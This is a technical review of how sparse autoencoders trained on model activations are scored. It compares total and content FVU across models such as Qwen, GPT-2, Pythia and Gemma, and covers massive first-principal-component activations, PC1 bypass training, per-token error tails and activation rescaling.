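$v_1$ is the PC1 direction, estimated from 50,000 centered training activations. "Content" means everything outside PC1, whether or not it relates to the meaning of the text.

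### Content error by model

The scores below come from 200,000 WikiText test tokens. They leave out Llama-3.1-70B, which appears only in the experiments on how stable the directions are.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 891 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 30.6 |
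| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 26.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 22.2 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.03% | 14.9% | 14.5 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.04% | 11.3% | 5.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

The dominance factor, which uses only PC1's share, predicts the last column to within 0.2 percent. Total FVU is therefore misleading for comparing these models. Qwen-2.5-7B has the lowest total FVU but the highest content FVU, while Pythia-70M has the lowest content FVU and a total FVU 55 times Qwen's.

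A content FVU of 33 percent is high, but Delisle and Tan found that principal component analysis did worse with 64 components in addition to PC1. In Qwen, the 64 components after PC1 left 59 percent of the content variance unexplained, and choosing the best 64 separately for each token left 47 percent. The SAE left 32 percent on the same data, even though its 64 directions also had to reconstruct PC1.

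Within one model and layer, SAEs rank in the same order on content FVU and total FVU. On GPT-2, doubling the dictionary lowered the content FVU from 14.9 to 13.1 percent and the total FVU from 0.68 to 0.59 percent. Doubling the number of active directions lowered them to 11.3 and 0.51 percent.

### Active directions spent on PC1

Part of the content error comes from how TopK SAEs handle tokens with massive activations. Delisle and Tan called a dictionary direction PC1-aligned if its squared cosine with PC1 was at least 0.01. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active directions on tokens with very large norms were PC1-aligned, leaving about one for everything else. *Size Doesn't Matter* similarly reports that most of the features a BatchTopK SAE activated on high-norm tokens were ones that respond to norm.

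A likely reason is that TopK keeps only the largest pre-activations. Suppose a token's component along PC1 is 3,000 and each latent's encoder direction is roughly the same as its decoder direction. A latent whose direction has a cosine of only 0.1 with PC1 then gets a pre-activation of about 300. A latent that represents the word itself would rarely get one that high, so TopK would usually drop it.

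These tokens make up only 1.4 to 2.9 percent of the text. In GPT-2 the squared error outside PC1 is smaller on them than on ordinary tokens, but in Qwen it is 18 times as large, so they account for about a quarter of Qwen's content error. PC1 also dominates Qwen's ordinary tokens. About 27 of their 64 active directions are PC1-aligned, compared with 3 in GPT-2 and 1 in Pythia-1.4B. On Qwen tokens with norms below ten times the median, content FVU is 21 times total FVU, which implies that PC1 holds about 95 percent of their variance.

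TopK also does not push an SAE to use a single direction for PC1. Suppose the activation is $a$ times $v_1$, and the dictionary has two directions at 60 degrees to $v_1$ on opposite sides. With a coefficient of $a$ on each, their sideways parts cancel and the sum is exactly $a\,v_1$. Infinitely many such combinations work equally well, so SAEs trained from different random starting points settle on different ones. The directions that most affect the model's predictions are therefore the least reproducible. Delisle and Tan ranked directions by how much cross-entropy rises when they are deleted. In the five worst-affected models, only 5 to 11 percent of the top 50 had a close match in another run, compared with 47 to 63 percent of the whole dictionary.

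Fixing the instability does not recover the lost content, however. A small penalty on the size of the coefficients raised the top-50 rate in GPT-2 from 6 to 95 percent but lowered content FVU only from 13.94 to 13.87 percent. In another GPT-2 experiment, initializing one direction along PC1 reduced the typical number of partly aligned directions from 65 to 1, but content FVU rose from 14.9 to 16.5 percent, perhaps because about a quarter fewer directions stayed in use.

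Directions that represent PC1 aren't necessarily wasted. Gemma Scope contains pairs of directions that point opposite ways along PC1 and are active on a large share of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that such frequently active directions contribute to the model's computation and aren't just training noise.

### Training with PC1 bypassed

As a remedy, Delisle and Tan propose subtracting the PC1 component from each centered activation, training the SAE on what remains, and adding the PC1 component and the mean back to the SAE's output. The model still receives PC1 exactly, but the SAE no longer explains any of it.

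They also measured how much cross-entropy increases when the reconstruction replaces the activation. These figures come from one SAE of each kind per model, tested on 256 passages.

| Model | Reduction in content FVU | Splice cost, standard | Splice cost, bypass | Reduction in splice cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33.9% | 0.115 | 0.065 | 43.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9% | 0.089 | 0.086 | 3.2% |
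| GPT-2 | 2.2% | 0.081 | 0.074 | 8.3% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.9% | 0.238 | 0.213 | 10.6% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.6% | 0.108 | 0.097 | 10.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 1.4% | 0.159 | 0.147 | 7.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.2% | 0.089 | 0.084 | 4.7% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.9% | 0.176 | 0.175 | 0.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.8% | 0.080 | 0.078 | 2.8% |

Qwen is the only model with a large gain in content FVU. The bypass SAE has a small advantage because it uses the PC1 coefficient in addition to 64 active directions. When Delisle and Tan cut it to 63 active directions, it kept 99 percent of its gain in content FVU on Qwen but only 68 to 80 percent on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B.

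In seven of the nine models, splice cost fell by a larger percentage than content FVU. Keeping the PC1 component exact may itself help the model, or bypass may remove errors on tokens that matter more than most, since later tokens attend strongly to those with massive activations. The gain on GPT-2 is doubtful because a second evaluation, with three SAEs of each kind and 64 passages, gave a cross-entropy of 4.114 for both the standard and the bypass SAE. The gains on Qwen, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B held up.

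The second evaluation also included whitening, which rescales the principal components to roughly equal variance before training and undoes the rescaling afterwards. The bypass SAEs here have 63 active directions plus the PC1 coefficient.

| Model | Method | Total FVU | Content FVU | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Standard | 0.040% | 32.3% | 2.505 |
| | Bypass | 0.025% | 20.2% | 2.465 |
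| | Whitening | 0.096% | 19.6% | 2.465 |
| GPT-2 | Standard | 0.435% | 13.7% | 4.114 |
| | Bypass | 0.428% | 13.4% | 4.116 |
| | Whitening | 0.492% | 13.4% | 4.136 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Standard | 0.907% | 22.1% | 3.196 |
| | Bypass | 0.897% | 21.9% | 3.184 |
| | Whitening | 0.952% | 21.8% | 3.202 |

On Qwen, whitening gives 2.4 times the total FVU of the standard SAE, yet the model performs better with whitening than with the standard SAE, and exactly as well as with bypass. Content FVU is consistent with this result. On GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, whitening slightly lowers content FVU but raises cross-entropy, and total FVU correctly ranks it last. These differences are small, but they give no reason to prefer content FVU when content errors differ by only a few tenths of a percentage point.

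### Released dictionaries

Most public SAEs were trained on far more than five million tokens. Delisle and Tan scored 50 released SAEs from five collections on WikiText passages of up to 128 tokens. They followed each developer's rules for normalizing activations and excluding tokens, except in the first of the two Qwen Scope rows.

| Collection | Model | SAEs | Median ratio of content to total FVU | Range |
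|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 1.02 | 1.02–1.06 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | GPT-2 | 2 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 24 | 1.05 | 1.04–1.56 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma-3-1B | 12 | 2.1 | 1.35–2.20 |
| Qwen Scope, all tokens | Qwen3-8B | 6 | 98.8 | 4.0–220 |
| Qwen Scope, extreme norms left out | Qwen3-8B | 6 | 1.03 | 1.03–1.09 |

Gemma Scope's ratios are highest at the middle layers of its models, which researchers study most often. Within a layer, the ratio is nearly the same for every SAE, whatever its size or sparsity, so total FVU ranks those SAEs correctly. Total FVU is less reliable for comparing SAEs at different layers. For example, two Gemma Scope 2 SAEs at layers 13 and 22, each with 16,000 directions and about 60 active, have total FVUs of 12.4 and 20.0 percent. The layer 13 SAE looks much better by this measure, but their content FVUs are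 nearly equal, at 27.4 and 27.3 percent.

The developers' exclusion of special tokens explains most of the low ratios. *Gemma Scope* left these tokens out of both training and evaluation, and Llama Scope's evaluation convention also excludes them. This removes the source of the problem in Gemma 2, because *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* found massive activations in Gemma-2-2B and 9B only when the text began with the start marker. In Gemma 3, massive activations were smaller without the marker but still present, which fits the higher ratio for Gemma Scope 2.

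OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs work on normalized activations. The same dictionary has a ratio of 1.03 on the normalized activations and 10.9 on the original ones. The normalized ratio is arguably more relevant, since GPT-2's own layers normalize in nearly the same way.

Qwen Scope's high ratio has another cause. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) introduces SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models. During training, its developers discarded activations with extremely large norms, which were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and 8B, especially on the first token of each text. The report doesn't give the cutoff, so Delisle and Tan tried 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm. At layers 7 and 18, each cutoff removed about 0.8 percent of tokens, or roughly one in 128, which is the first token of each passage.

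Dropping these extreme tokens changes both scores. With all tokens included, the layer 18 SAE with 100 active directions has a total FVU of 15 percent, so it seems to explain 85 percent of the variance. But its error outside PC1 is nearly 16 times the content variance, far worse than always returning the mean. Without the extreme tokens, both FVUs are about 28 percent. The SAE learned nothing about these tokens in training, yet including them improves its total score and makes its content score much worse. At layer 30 the choice of cutoff matters, because the extreme tokens there are between 10 and 20 times as long as the median. The two lower cutoffs bring the ratio down to about 1.09, and the highest leaves it at 4.

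### Token position, text length and depth

PC1's dominance comes from a single token per text in some models and from many tokens in others. Delisle and Tan recomputed PC1 after leaving out the first position:

| Model | PC1's share, all tokens | PC1's share without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, run without the start marker | 98.2% | 91.3% |
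| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |

Leaving out the first token is enough to make the pooled FVU trustworthy for GPT-2 and for Llama with its start marker. If Llama runs without the marker, other tokens seem to acquire massive activations, and leaving out the first position hardly helps. In Gemma-2-2B, dropping all special tokens reduced PC1's share of the variance to 14.9 percent. In Pythia and Qwen, excluding tokens by position doesn't solve the problem.

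Text length also affects these scores. For a released Pythia-160M SAE, total FVU rose from 2.4 percent on 128-token texts to 11.9 percent on 2,049-token texts. PC1's share of the variance fell from 88 to 33 percent because first tokens were rarer in the longer texts. Content FVU fell only from 19.4 to 17.8 percent, so it is the more stable score here. Delisle and Tan ran their own models on short WikiText passages, often well under 128 tokens, so the PC1 shares in their main results are probably higher than they would be on long documents, at least for models whose extreme tokens are mostly at the start.

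PC1's share of the variance also changes with depth. In Pythia-160M, it rises from 5 percent at the embedding to 93 percent after layer 3, stays near that level until layer 7, and falls to 45 percent after layer 10. An untrained copy never exceeds about 5 percent, so PC1's dominance comes from training. After the trained model's final normalization, which prepares the vector for the unembedding, PC1 accounts for only 6 percent. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1's share is 94 percent at layer 3 and 93 percent at layer 12, but only 11 percent at the last layer.

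### Image activations

The same gap appears in DINOv2-base, an image model. Delisle and Tan trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32 active directions on its patch tokens after layer 8. PC1 accounted for 96 percent of the variance. Total FVU was 1.3 percent, but content FVU was 34 percent. Bypassing PC1 lowered content FVU only to 33.3 percent, compared with 34.4 percent when they bypassed a random direction.

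Registers changed total FVU far more than content FVU. In a version of DINOv2 trained with register tokens, PC1 held 4 percent of the variance and total FVU was 43 percent, about 33 times as high as without registers. Content FVU rose only from 34 to 44 percent. The registers seem to make the patches somewhat harder to reconstruct, but most of the increase in total FVU comes from PC1 no longer holding most of the variance. The experiment used only 512 training images from CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs, so the exact figures may not carry over to ordinary images. Varma and colleagues avoid mixing high-norm and ordinary patches by training a separate SAE on each kind and scaling each kind by its own constant.

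### Content FVU and the model's loss

Content FVU excludes PC1, but the models need it. Delisle and Tan replaced the PC1 component of every token with its average, which raised cross-entropy from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen-2.5-7B and from 2.60 to 4.61 in Llama-3.1-8B. An SAE that reconstructed PC1 badly would therefore be a bad SAE, and total FVU would show it. Most of the models need only a rough version of PC1. Replacing the component with its average at the same token position left cross-entropy almost unchanged in GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and the Gemma models, but raised it to 4.44 in Qwen.

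Errors outside PC1 raise cross-entropy much more for their size. Flattening PC1 in Qwen creates an error equal to 99.9 percent of the variance and adds 5.9 to the cross-entropy. The standard SAE's error is 0.04 percent of the variance and adds 0.115, about 50 times as much per unit of squared error. Part of this difference arises because cross-entropy levels off once the predictions are already bad, but the difference is still consistent with the view that total FVU puts far too much weight on PC1 in this model.

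Content FVU still weights the remaining directions by variance, which may not match how much the model uses them. Setting the second principal component to its average raised GPT-2's cross-entropy by 0.29, about 30 times as much as doing the same to a random direction, but it lowered Gemma-2-9B's by 0.09. Across the nine models, the rank correlation with splice cost, calculated from the published scores, is 0.15 for content FVU and −0.08 for total FVU. Pythia-70M has the lowest content FVU and the second-highest splice cost. Nine models are too few for a firm conclusion, and they differ in more than their SAEs, but neither score looks useful for predicting which model will have the highest splice cost. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a blog post, had already reported that variance explained can rise with scale at a fixed sparsity in middle layers while the SAE preserves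 the model's behavior less well, and attributed this to growing activation variance.

PC1 matters very little to an analyst who reads the activations. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on four text-labelling tasks, such as sentiment and news topic. On Qwen, average accuracy was 86.2 percent with the full activation, 86.3 percent with PC1 removed, and 38.7 percent with PC1 alone. The lower content error from bypass also didn't help much. When classifiers could use only 20 dictionary directions, average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between standard and bypass SAEs in all eight models tested. On Qwen, where bypass removed a third of the content error, the gain was 0.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.1 to 0.9.

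## Error on high-norm tokens and the tail of per-token error

Content FVU leaves out PC1 so that this direction can't dominate the score, but it still averages over all tokens. That average can look good while the SAE reconstructs a minority of tokens badly. *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler) describes an SAE that explains 77 percent of the variance overall but has an FVE of −184 on the quarter of tokens with the highest activation norms.

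### What an average hides

Suppose two SAEs both have a mean squared error of 1. The first has a squared error of 1 on every token, while the second has a squared error of 0.5 on 99 percent of tokens and 50.5 on the other 1 percent.

| | Mean | Median | 99.5th percentile | Share of total error from the worst 1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First SAE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| Second SAE | 1 | 0.5 | 50.5 | 50.5% |

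The second SAE is better for studying typical text, and the first is safer for studying unusual inputs. The median shows the error on a typical token, and a high percentile shows how large the error is on the worst tokens. The share of the total error from the worst 1 percent of tokens shows whether a few tokens account for most of the mean.

Researchers can compute these figures for either the squared error or the unexplained fraction $r_i$, and the choice affects which tokens count as worst. In the earlier twenty-token example, the two distant tokens have the largest squared errors but the smallest unexplained fractions.

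Another option is to split the tokens into quartiles by the length of their activations and score each quartile. Suppose group $q$ has $n_q$ of the $N$ tokens, a mean squared error of $\text{MSE}_q$, and a variance of $\text{Var}_q$ around its own mean. Its error can be divided by its own variance or by the variance of all tokens:

$$\text{FVU}_q = \frac{\text{MSE}_q}{\text{Var}_q}, \qquad c_q = \frac{n_q}{N}\cdot\frac{\text{MSE}_q}{\text{Var}}$$

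The contributions $c_q$ add up to the pooled FVU, but the group FVUs don't, and a group of nearly identical activations can have a very large FVU even when its error is small. Suppose the total variance is 100, and a quarter of the tokens have a variance of 0.01 among themselves and a mean squared error of 1. The group's FVU is 100 (an FVE of −99), but it adds only 0.25 percentage points to the pooled FVU. Reporting both the group FVU and $c_q$ lets readers see whether a high group FVU comes from a large error or a small variance within the group.

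### Why longer activations activate more directions

A standard encoder scores each direction $w_i$ by its inner product with the activation $x$, $w_i \cdot x = \lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert \cos\theta_i$. Doubling the length of the activation doubles every score, even though the cosines stay the same. Suppose the encoder vectors have length 1 and a direction becomes active when its score exceeds 10. The cosine then has to be above 0.1 for an activation of length 100, but only above 0.01 for one of length 1,000, so the longer activation also activates many directions that barely match it.

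These extra directions can make the reconstruction much too long. If the decoder directions equal the encoder vectors, a direction with cosine $c$ gets a coefficient of $c\lVert x\rVert$ and adds $c^2\lVert x\rVert$ to the reconstruction along the activation. About 330 active directions, each with a cosine of 0.17, would make the reconstruction roughly 9.5 times as long as the activation.

Under TopK, a token's norm scales all its scores equally, so it has little effect on which directions make the top $k$. During training, BatchTopK selects the highest scores across the whole batch, so high-norm tokens get more than their share of the active directions.

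Naihin and Stambler replaced the inner product with a cosine score:

$$s_i(x) = e^{b}\,\lVert x_c\rVert^{a}\cos(x_c, w_i) + b_{\text{enc},i}$$

Here $x_c$ is the activation minus the decoder's constant vector, and training sets the exponent $a$ and the scale $b$. The score is an inner product, apart from the scale, when $a=1$, and it doesn't depend on the length of $x_c$ when $a=0$. One version uses a single exponent for all features, and another gives each feature its own exponent and scale. All exponents start at 0 and can reach 1. The shared exponent settled at 0.26, so making $x_c$ ten times as long multiplies the scores by about 1.8, before the bias. The separate exponents averaged 0.08, and none exceeded 0.5.

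### Equal overall error on Qwen3-8B

Naihin and Stambler trained the SAEs on 500 million tokens of web text at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, with 65,536 directions and an average of 80 active. They tested the SAEs with single-feature probing, which picks the feature that best predicts a label, such as a text's language or topic, and measures the accuracy of a classifier that uses only that feature. The accuracies below are averages over eight datasets.

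| | Standard | Shared exponent | Separate exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| FVE, all tokens | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.771 |
| FVE, shortest quarter | 0.738 | 0.732 | 0.733 |
| FVE, second quarter | 0.763 | 0.760 | 0.762 |
| FVE, third quarter | 0.778 | 0.777 | 0.778 |
| FVE, longest quarter | −183.5 | 0.329 | 0.252 |
| Single-feature probing accuracy | 0.667 | 0.808 | 0.813 |

The overall FVEs and the probing accuracies are averages over three training runs, but the quartile scores come from one run. On the longest quarter of activations, the standard SAE's reconstructions are 9.5 times as long as the activations themselves. An independently trained SAE from the SAEBench project has an FVE of −136 on that quarter, so the failure isn't limited to one training run. Yet all three SAEs preserved the model's predictions about equally well when their reconstructions replaced the activations.

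### Can 0.77 and −184 both be right?

Naihin and Stambler explain in a footnote that each quartile's FVE uses the variance within that quartile. They write that this variance is small for the highest-norm quarter relative to the total, so its large error adds only modestly to the overall score. That quarter can't contribute more than the overall FVU of 0.23, so with a quartile FVU of 184.5, its internal variance would have to be less than 0.5 percent of the total.

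The reported lengths contradict this explanation. If a reconstruction is 9.5 times as long as the activation, the error vector is at least 8.5 times as long as the activation, and its squared length is at least 72 times as large. The longest quarter of tokens has at least the average squared length, which is at least as large as the total variance. If the ratio of 9.5 is typical of that quarter, the pooled FVU is therefore at least 72/4, or 18, and the overall FVE is at most −17. Averaging the ratios token by token doesn't remove the contradiction, because the unexplained fraction would still be about 72 or more on a quarter of the tokens. The footnote doesn't resolve it either, and the paper gives no rule for leaving out tokens that might explain the difference.

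A failure on far fewer tokens would fit the figures if the overall FVE excludes those tokens. Suppose 3.5 percent of the longest quarter, or 0.9 percent of all tokens, have activations 50 times as long as the rest, and the SAE reconstructs these activations at 14.4 times their actual length and the others normally. The quarter's FVE is then about −183, and its average reconstruction is 9.6 times as long as its average activation.

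Several combinations of numbers could produce this match, so it proves little by itself. But Delisle and Tan found that about 0.8 percent of tokens had extreme lengths at the same layer of the same model, in passages of up to 128 tokens. *Size Doesn't Matter* also reports two FVEs, about 0.72 and at least 0.97, for SAEs trained on 50 million tokens. These appear to be the same SAEs, because the probing accuracies are identical, which suggests that the formula or the set of tokens differed between evaluations.

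The quartile score is an average, so it can't show whether the SAE fails throughout the quarter of tokens with the highest norms or only on a few extreme ones, which make up less than 1 percent of all tokens. Percentiles of the error within that quarter would distinguish the two cases.

### Selecting features or weighting the loss

Squared error gives long activations more weight in training. To test whether this explains the difference in probing accuracy, Naihin and Stambler kept the inner-product encoder but divided each token's squared error by the activation's length or by its squared length. Dividing by the squared length amounts to training on the squared relative error. Probing accuracy rose only from 0.530 to 0.532 and 0.536, compared with 0.648 for the cosine SAE. Across probes with one, two and five features, reweighting closed 2 to 7 percent of the gap. At least for probing, how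 the encoder selects features matters much more than how the loss weights tokens.

The paper also compares the features that the two kinds of SAE learn. It finds 8,661 pairs of features that activate on the same tokens and have similar decoder directions. The standard SAE has 55,789 unpaired features, and 86 percent of their activations fall on the highest-norm quarter of tokens, compared with 57 percent for the cosine SAE's unpaired features. When probes could use only paired features, the accuracy gap shrank from 14.9 to 2.0 percentage points. Naihin and Stambler conclude that the standard SAE uses most of its dictionary to detect norm and never learns many features that represent content.

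Another of their experiments suggests that this claim is too strong. They applied the cosine score to the existing weights of a standard SAE trained on 50 million tokens. Probing accuracy rose from 0.694 to 0.763, nearly matching the 0.766 of an SAE trained with the cosine score, although the FVE fell from 0.709 to 0.599. Many of the useful directions were therefore already in the standard dictionary, but the inner-product score made them hard to use. The standard SAE's features were also no harder to describe, since a language model judged about 20 percent of the features interpretable in each kind of SAE.

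The size of the probing gap is also uncertain. In three comparisons with the same model, layer, dictionary size and 50-million-token budget, the standard SAE's accuracy was 0.530, 0.694 and 0.731. The cosine SAE was 7 to 12 points more accurate each time.

### How much length matters to the model

The argument for ignoring length is based partly on the swap test described earlier, which Naihin and Stambler ran on 500 token pairs at each of three layers of Qwen3-8B. Swapping directions changed the output 87 to 2,560 times as much as swapping lengths, and the ratio grew with depth.

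A harsher test, which rescaled a token's length by factors between 0.5 and 5, gave much smaller ratios. Replacing the token's direction with a random one changed the output only 2.2 times as much as rescaling did at layer 9, 3.5 times as much at layer 18, and 11.6 times as much at layer 27. The usual differences in length between tokens hardly affect the output, but several-fold errors do, so a reconstruction 9.5 times too long is probably harmful.

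The cosine score isn't always better. In classifying the sentiment of product reviews, the standard SAE scored 0.915 and the version with separate exponents scored 0.880, perhaps because vector length carries information about sentiment. The version with a shared exponent scored 0.924, though, so the drop depends on the design. The overall gain was also smaller on Gemma-2-2B, at 3.4 points.

The other exception is the deep layers of models with LayerNorm, a normalization that subtracts the mean of the coordinates. Naihin and Stambler removed one feature's direction at a time from the activations and tested whether the cosine or the inner product better predicted the size of the effect on the output across tokens. In Pythia-2.8B, the cosine was better for nearly all features at layer 8 but for only 40 percent at layer 24. Falcon-7B showed a similar decline. They suggest that subtracting the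 mean preserves some information about length, but they didn't test this.

In the same comparison on Qwen3-8B, the cosine was better for 44 percent of features at layer 9 and 78 percent at layer 27. Part of this advantage came from comparing short tokens with long ones. Within a single quartile of length, the cosine was better for 40 to 70 percent of features.

### Position in the text

Error depends on position even among tokens with ordinary activation norms. *Gemma Scope* reports reconstruction loss by position, excluding special tokens, for SAEs with 131,000 directions at the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. The loss is close to zero at the start of the text and rises rapidly over the first few tokens. It then keeps rising and gradually levels off for residual stream SAEs, is almost flat after 100 tokens for attention output SAEs, and peaks around the tenth token before declining slightly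 for MLP output SAEs. *Gemma Scope* suggests that attention does more when there is more earlier text to draw on, whereas MLPs mostly process local patterns.

Gao and colleagues also found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct and suggested that their activations contain more features. A TopK SAE can't use more active directions on the harder tokens. An evaluation on short texts therefore understates the error on long documents, even without massive activations. Engels and colleagues studied the error vector only on tokens after position 200 to keep position from affecting their results.

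In GPT-2 small, the first token has a very large norm and the lowest normalized error. But Gao and colleagues found that, in layers where its norm is much larger than those of other tokens, replacing activations with reconstructions at the first position damaged the model's predictions more than replacing them elsewhere. They think the large component of the first token's activation matters for predictions at later tokens. A token can therefore be in the lowest percentile of relative error and still be one of the most harmful to reconstruct incorrectly.

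### Rare tokens and unusual text

SAEs also reconstruct rare tokens less well. Dooms and Wilhelm (2024), in *Tokenized SAEs*, measured the squared error for single tokens placed after the start marker, using public SAEs for layers 5, 8 and 11 of GPT-2 small. The error was lower for tokens that are more common in OpenWebText. The pattern was weaker for pairs of tokens, perhaps because many of the pairs contain common tokens.

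They attribute this to very uneven training data. Some short sequences occur more than a million times as often as others, so an SAE lowers its average error by nearly memorizing the common ones. To counter this, Dooms and Wilhelm gave the SAE a learned vector for each vocabulary item and added the current token's vector to the reconstruction. These SAEs matched the error of ordinary ones with about 25 percent fewer active directions, but that figure is an average and doesn't show how much rare tokens benefited.

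Differences between kinds of text can also be large. On the Pile, a collection of text from many sources, the Gemma Scope SAEs raised the model's cross-entropy least on formulaic mathematics problems and most on Europarl, a multilingual set of parliamentary proceedings. *Gemma Scope* attributes the Europarl result to training text that was mostly English. *Breaking the Block* (2025), a study of SAEs for instruction-tuned models, reports squared error on special tokens separately. Such a breakdown is useful when researchers already suspect that a group of tokens is hard to reconstruct.

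Researchers can also put more weight on the worst cases during training. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) uses a tilted loss to fine-tune SAEs on text from one subject area. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, the tilted loss is

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i e^{t\,\ell_i}\right).$$

The tilted loss approaches the ordinary mean as $t$ approaches zero and the largest loss as $t$ grows. According to the paper, a large $t$ covers more rare concepts but gives less precise control over each one. If $\ell_i$ is squared error, the tilt would favor high-norm activations even more than the usual loss does, so relative error seems safer for models with massive activations.

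### The shape of the tail

Naihin and Stambler describe activation lengths as heavy-tailed, as researchers often do, but they don't fit a distribution. Nobody seems to have published a fit for the per-token error of SAEs either. "Heavy tail" therefore describes a few very large values, not a measured exponent.

An exponent would say how much to trust an average. Suppose the share of tokens with a squared error above $t$ falls in proportion to $t^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is 1 or less, the mean never settles as the sample grows. If it is between 1 and 2, the mean settles slowly. For a distribution that follows this law throughout, the worst 1 percent of tokens hold a fraction $0.01^{\,1-1/\alpha}$ of the total error:

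| Exponent $\alpha$ | Share of total error from the worst 1% |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 46% |
| 1.5 | 22% |
| 3 | 5% |

Real activation lengths may not follow a smooth distribution. Delisle and Tan's three cutoffs removed about the same share of tokens at layers 7 and 18 of Qwen3-8B, so almost no tokens in those layers are between 5 and 20 times the median length, and the extreme ones form a separate group. If their errors also form a separate group, a single exponent fitted to all tokens would describe neither group well. Reporting the extreme group's size and error, with percentiles for the remaining tokens, would be more informative. Larger dictionaries may not remove the tail of per-token error, because SAEs of different sizes tend to reconstruct the same tokens poorly.

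## Rescaling, whitening and subtracting the previous layer

Activations differ in length between layers and between tokens, so most developers rescale them before training an SAE. Dividing all of a layer's activations by one number only changes the units. Other kinds of preprocessing change which errors training reduces first, and an SAE that explains less variance can then do better on other tests.

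### One divisor per layer

Suppose a developer divides every activation at a layer by the same number $c$. The squared error of any given reconstruction falls by a factor of $c^2$, and so does the variance, so the FVU stays the same. Training may still produce a different SAE. With an L1 penalty of strength $\lambda$, the loss on the rescaled activations is

$$\left\lVert \frac{x-\hat x}{c}\right\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i \frac{f_i}{c} = \frac{1}{c^2}\left(\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda c \sum_i f_i\right).$$

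Training on the rescaled activations with strength $\lambda$ is therefore the same as training on the original ones with strength $\lambda c$. If the penalty counts active directions, as it does for JumpReLU SAEs, the equivalent strength is $\lambda c^2$. TopK SAEs have no such penalty, so the division doesn't change their objective.

In the earlier example of shrinkage, a penalty with $\lambda = 2$ turned an activation of length 10 into a reconstruction of length 9, so the squared error was 1 percent of the squared length. In a layer with the same structure but activations ten times as long, the same penalty turns 100 into 99, and the error is 0.01 percent. The SAE for the longer layer also keeps more weak directions, so its L0 is higher. Dividing that layer's activations by ten before training removes both differences.

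This is why *Gemma Scope* rescales activations. Their raw norms in Gemma 2 vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and sublayers, so the developers divided each set of activations by a fixed number to give it a mean squared norm of 1. Their settings for the sparsity penalty and for learning the thresholds then transferred more reliably between layers. After training, the developers incorporated the scale into the SAEs' parameters so that users can apply the SAEs to raw activations. For a JumpReLU SAE, this only requires multiplying the biases and thresholds by $c$, which also multiplies every coefficient by $c$.

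An early forum proposal addressed the same problem in GPT-2 small, where one L1 penalty gave very different sparsity at different layers. It limited the coefficients to between 0 and 1, so they could not grow with the activation, and multiplied the penalty by the squared average norm of the layer. This removed most of the shrinkage, but training took longer and the squared error was slightly higher.

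Developers of more recent SAEs follow several rules:

| SAEs | Preprocessing before training | Weight of long tokens in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| *Gemma Scope* | Divide by one number per layer and site, for a mean squared norm of 1 | Unchanged |
| Anthropic's 2024 rule | Divide by one number, for a mean norm of $\sqrt{d}$ | Unchanged |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | Subtract the average of each token's coordinates, then scale the vector to length 1 | Much lower |
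| Qwen Scope | Discard activations with extreme norms | Zero for the discarded tokens |
| Delisle and Tan, standard SAEs | Subtract the dataset mean | Unchanged |

*Gemma Scope* describes Anthropic's rule as similar in spirit to its own. But in Gemma 2 2B, where $d$ is 2,304, Anthropic's rule makes activations about 48 times as long as *Gemma Scope*'s does, so the same reconstructions have about 2,300 times the squared error. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* uses explained variance as its main measure because it leaves activations at their original scale, which makes the raw error hard to interpret.

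### A divisor for each token

Dividing each token's activation by its length changes the objective, because it divides that token's squared error by its squared length. The FVU of a given reconstruction then depends on whether researchers compute it on the rescaled or the original vectors.

Suppose 99 ordinary tokens have length 50 and one token has length 3,000, with a mean activation close to zero. An SAE trained on vectors of length 1 leaves a squared error of 0.2 on each ordinary token and 0.001 on the long one:

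| | Squared error, each ordinary token | Squared error, long token | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors of length 1 | 0.2 | 0.001 | 20% |
| Original activations | 500 | 9,000 | 0.6% |

The 20 percent describes a typical token much better, but the rescaled score omits the size of the error on the long token. That error has a length of 95, almost twice the length of an ordinary activation, and later sublayers add their outputs to the stream at its original scale. The rescaled score also takes each token's length as given, so that length has to be supplied separately to recover the original activation. Researchers should therefore report the error for both the original and rescaled activations, as Delisle and Tan did for OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionary.

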